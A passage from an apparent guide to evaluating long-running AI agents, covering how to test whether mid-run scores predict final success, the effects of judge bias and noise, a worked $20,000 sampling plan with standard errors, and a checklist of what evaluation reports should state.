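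In an agent evaluation, the choice of agent replaces the treatment. The last condition requires two runs of a task with the same mid-run score to have the same chance of success, whichever agent produced them. A slow agent that usually improves late breaks this condition, as does an agent that passes every visible check but leaves more latent errors.

### Test a mid-run score before relying on it

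In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the medical research to tests of AI products. He proves that a score can predict results for individual cases but not which product changes will help. The reverse is also possible. An evaluator who wants to stop weak runs therefore needs different evidence from one who wants to rank agents.

Both can start by running a random sample of tasks to the end, several times with each agent. They record the mid-run score at a fixed time or step and hide the run's outcome from whoever assigns the score.

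The evaluator calculates the score's within-task AUROC to test whether it can distinguish successful runs from failed ones. A task with two successes and two failures by the same agent gives four success-failure pairs to compare. Tasks where the agent always succeeds or always fails give none, so the evaluator may need many tasks.

The score should also add to what the evaluator already knows. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested this on 1,255 finished runs in which agents wrote tests to expose known software bugs. A hidden check that used the real bug fix determined the true outcome. Four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters added nothing measurable to a prediction based on cost and a visible check. A 32-billion-parameter judge raised AUROC by 0.050, but that gain shrank to 0.020, with a margin of error that included zero, after the researchers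 added eight simple counts to the prediction, such as the number of searches and test runs.

Giving the largest judge the result of the visible check raised its AUROC by 0.103, so a score can look much better if information about the result reaches the judge. All these judges read complete runs, and a judge reading only half a run would have less evidence.

To test whether a mid-run score can rank agents, the evaluator compares each agent's average mid-run score with its average final result. With few agents, the two rankings can match by chance. A score unrelated to the final result puts three agents in the right order one time in six. The evaluator should also check whether the gaps between agents are about the same size in the mid-run scores and the final results.

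Noise can make a good progress score look like a poor predictor of the final result. In one of Schultzberg's examples, early changes explain 60% of the variation in final changes, but measurement error makes it look like 24%. Combining different groups can have the opposite effect. He constructs two groups in which early and final changes are unrelated, but when the groups are combined, early changes appear to explain 81% of the variation. A sample that mixes very weak and very strong agents could make almost any progress score look good, even one that couldn't separate two closely matched agents.

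A biased judge can reverse the result. Schultzberg calculates that a real two-point improvement would look like a loss of 0.25 points if the judge were three percentage points less likely to recognise good work from the new version. Adding tasks would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

The last check is whether the relationship between checkpoint scores and final results holds for a new agent. The evaluator can leave out one agent at a time, use the others to estimate how scores change between the checkpoint and the end, and test how well that estimate predicts the omitted agent's final result. A new model may still behave differently from all of them, so some of its runs must continue to the end. If the evaluator later relies on the checkpoint score alone, a random sample of full runs is the only way to notice that the relationship has changed.

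The evaluator should set the pass mark for an early score before seeing the results. If the score will be used to rank agents, the error in the predicted gap between them should be clearly smaller than the difference that would change the decision. A score that fails can still serve a narrower purpose. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* uses a one-hour screen only to check that a new agent loads and runs, and uses about a thousand runs to confirm any improvement.

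### A $20,000 plan

At $50 a full run, $20,000 buys 400 runs, enough for two agents to attempt 50 tasks four times each. If each agent solves about half the tasks, a single pass/fail result has a variance of 0.25. If 0.15 of this comes from differences between tasks and 0.10 from differences between runs of the same task, the between-task share is 60%, within the 30% to 77% range that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA.

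The standard error of one agent's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{50}+\frac{0.10}{200}}=0.059$$

or 5.9 percentage points. Treating the 200 runs as independent would give 3.5 points, which is too optimistic because four runs of one task aren't evidence about four different tasks.

For the comparison, suppose the agents mostly find the same tasks hard, with a correlation of 0.8 between their chances of success. The variance of their true difference from task to task is then $2 \times 0.15 \times (1-0.8)=0.06$, and the standard error of the average difference is

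$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{50}+\frac{0.10+0.10}{200}}=0.047$$

The standard error of the difference between the agents' scores is 4.7 points, compared with 8.4 if each agent had attempted a different set of tasks. The 95% margin of error is about nine points either way. The plan would detect a real gap of 13 points about four times out of five, but it can't settle a decision that depends on a three-point difference.

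The same 400 runs give a more precise comparison when they cover more tasks:

| Tasks | Runs of each task by each agent | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 5.8 points |
| 50 | 4 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 2 | 4.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.6 points |

If the evaluator cares only about the tasks on the list, the standard error is 3.2 points in every row. With one run of each task, the evaluator can't measure consistency or test whether a mid-run score predicts the result among runs of the same task. The gain in precision may also not justify the work of writing and checking 150 extra tasks.

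Suppose shorter runs cost $10 each, roughly in line with the first hour's share of spending in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. The same money then buys 2,000 runs. If the variances stay the same, running the 50 tasks 20 times with each agent lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.7 points to 3.7, while running 250 tasks four times with each agent lowers it to 2.1.

But a shorter limit can shift the true gap between the agents. If the shift is $b$ points, the typical total error is $\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+b^2}$, where SE is the standard error. The shorter plan is more accurate than the full one only if the shift is below 2.8 points with 50 tasks, or 4.2 points with 250.

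In the earlier comparison, a one-hour limit would have lowered GPT-6-astra's score by 2.6 points and hy4's by at least nine, shifting the gap between them by more than six. Full runs are therefore better for comparing these two agents, even though there are fewer of them, but shorter runs are better when the limit would lower both agents' scores by about the same amount.

An evaluator who doesn't yet know how the limit affects the agents can pay for the 400 full runs and grade each one both an hour in and at the end. The evaluator can then use the results to judge whether shorter runs would be enough for the next comparison of similar agents.

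### What to report

A report on long tasks should state:

- the decision that the evaluation serves and the smallest difference that matters
- the model version, the scaffold and their settings
- how the grader defines success and how the evaluator treated runs that broke the rules
- how many tasks there were, how the evaluator chose them, and the results by task length
- the limits on time, steps, tokens and money, how often each agent reached one, and which runs the evaluator restarted
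- the number of runs per task and a margin of error for the difference between agents, calculated by task
- whether the headline figure is for a single attempt, the best of several, or success every time
- costs, rule violations and harmful incidents, separately from the success rate
- for any mid-run score, when the evaluator took it and how well it predicted full results for these agents

Several signs suggest that a report is misleading:

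- It presents a gap of two or three points from a single run of each task, with no margin of error.
- It leaves out runs that crashed or reached the limit.
- The limit stopped one agent far more often than another, and the report draws conclusions about ability.
- One agent's score is the best of several attempts and another's comes from a single attempt.
- It gives partial credit but no pass rate.
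- It supports stopping individual runs with an AUROC that compares runs of different tasks.
- It validated its mid-run score only on older or weaker agents.
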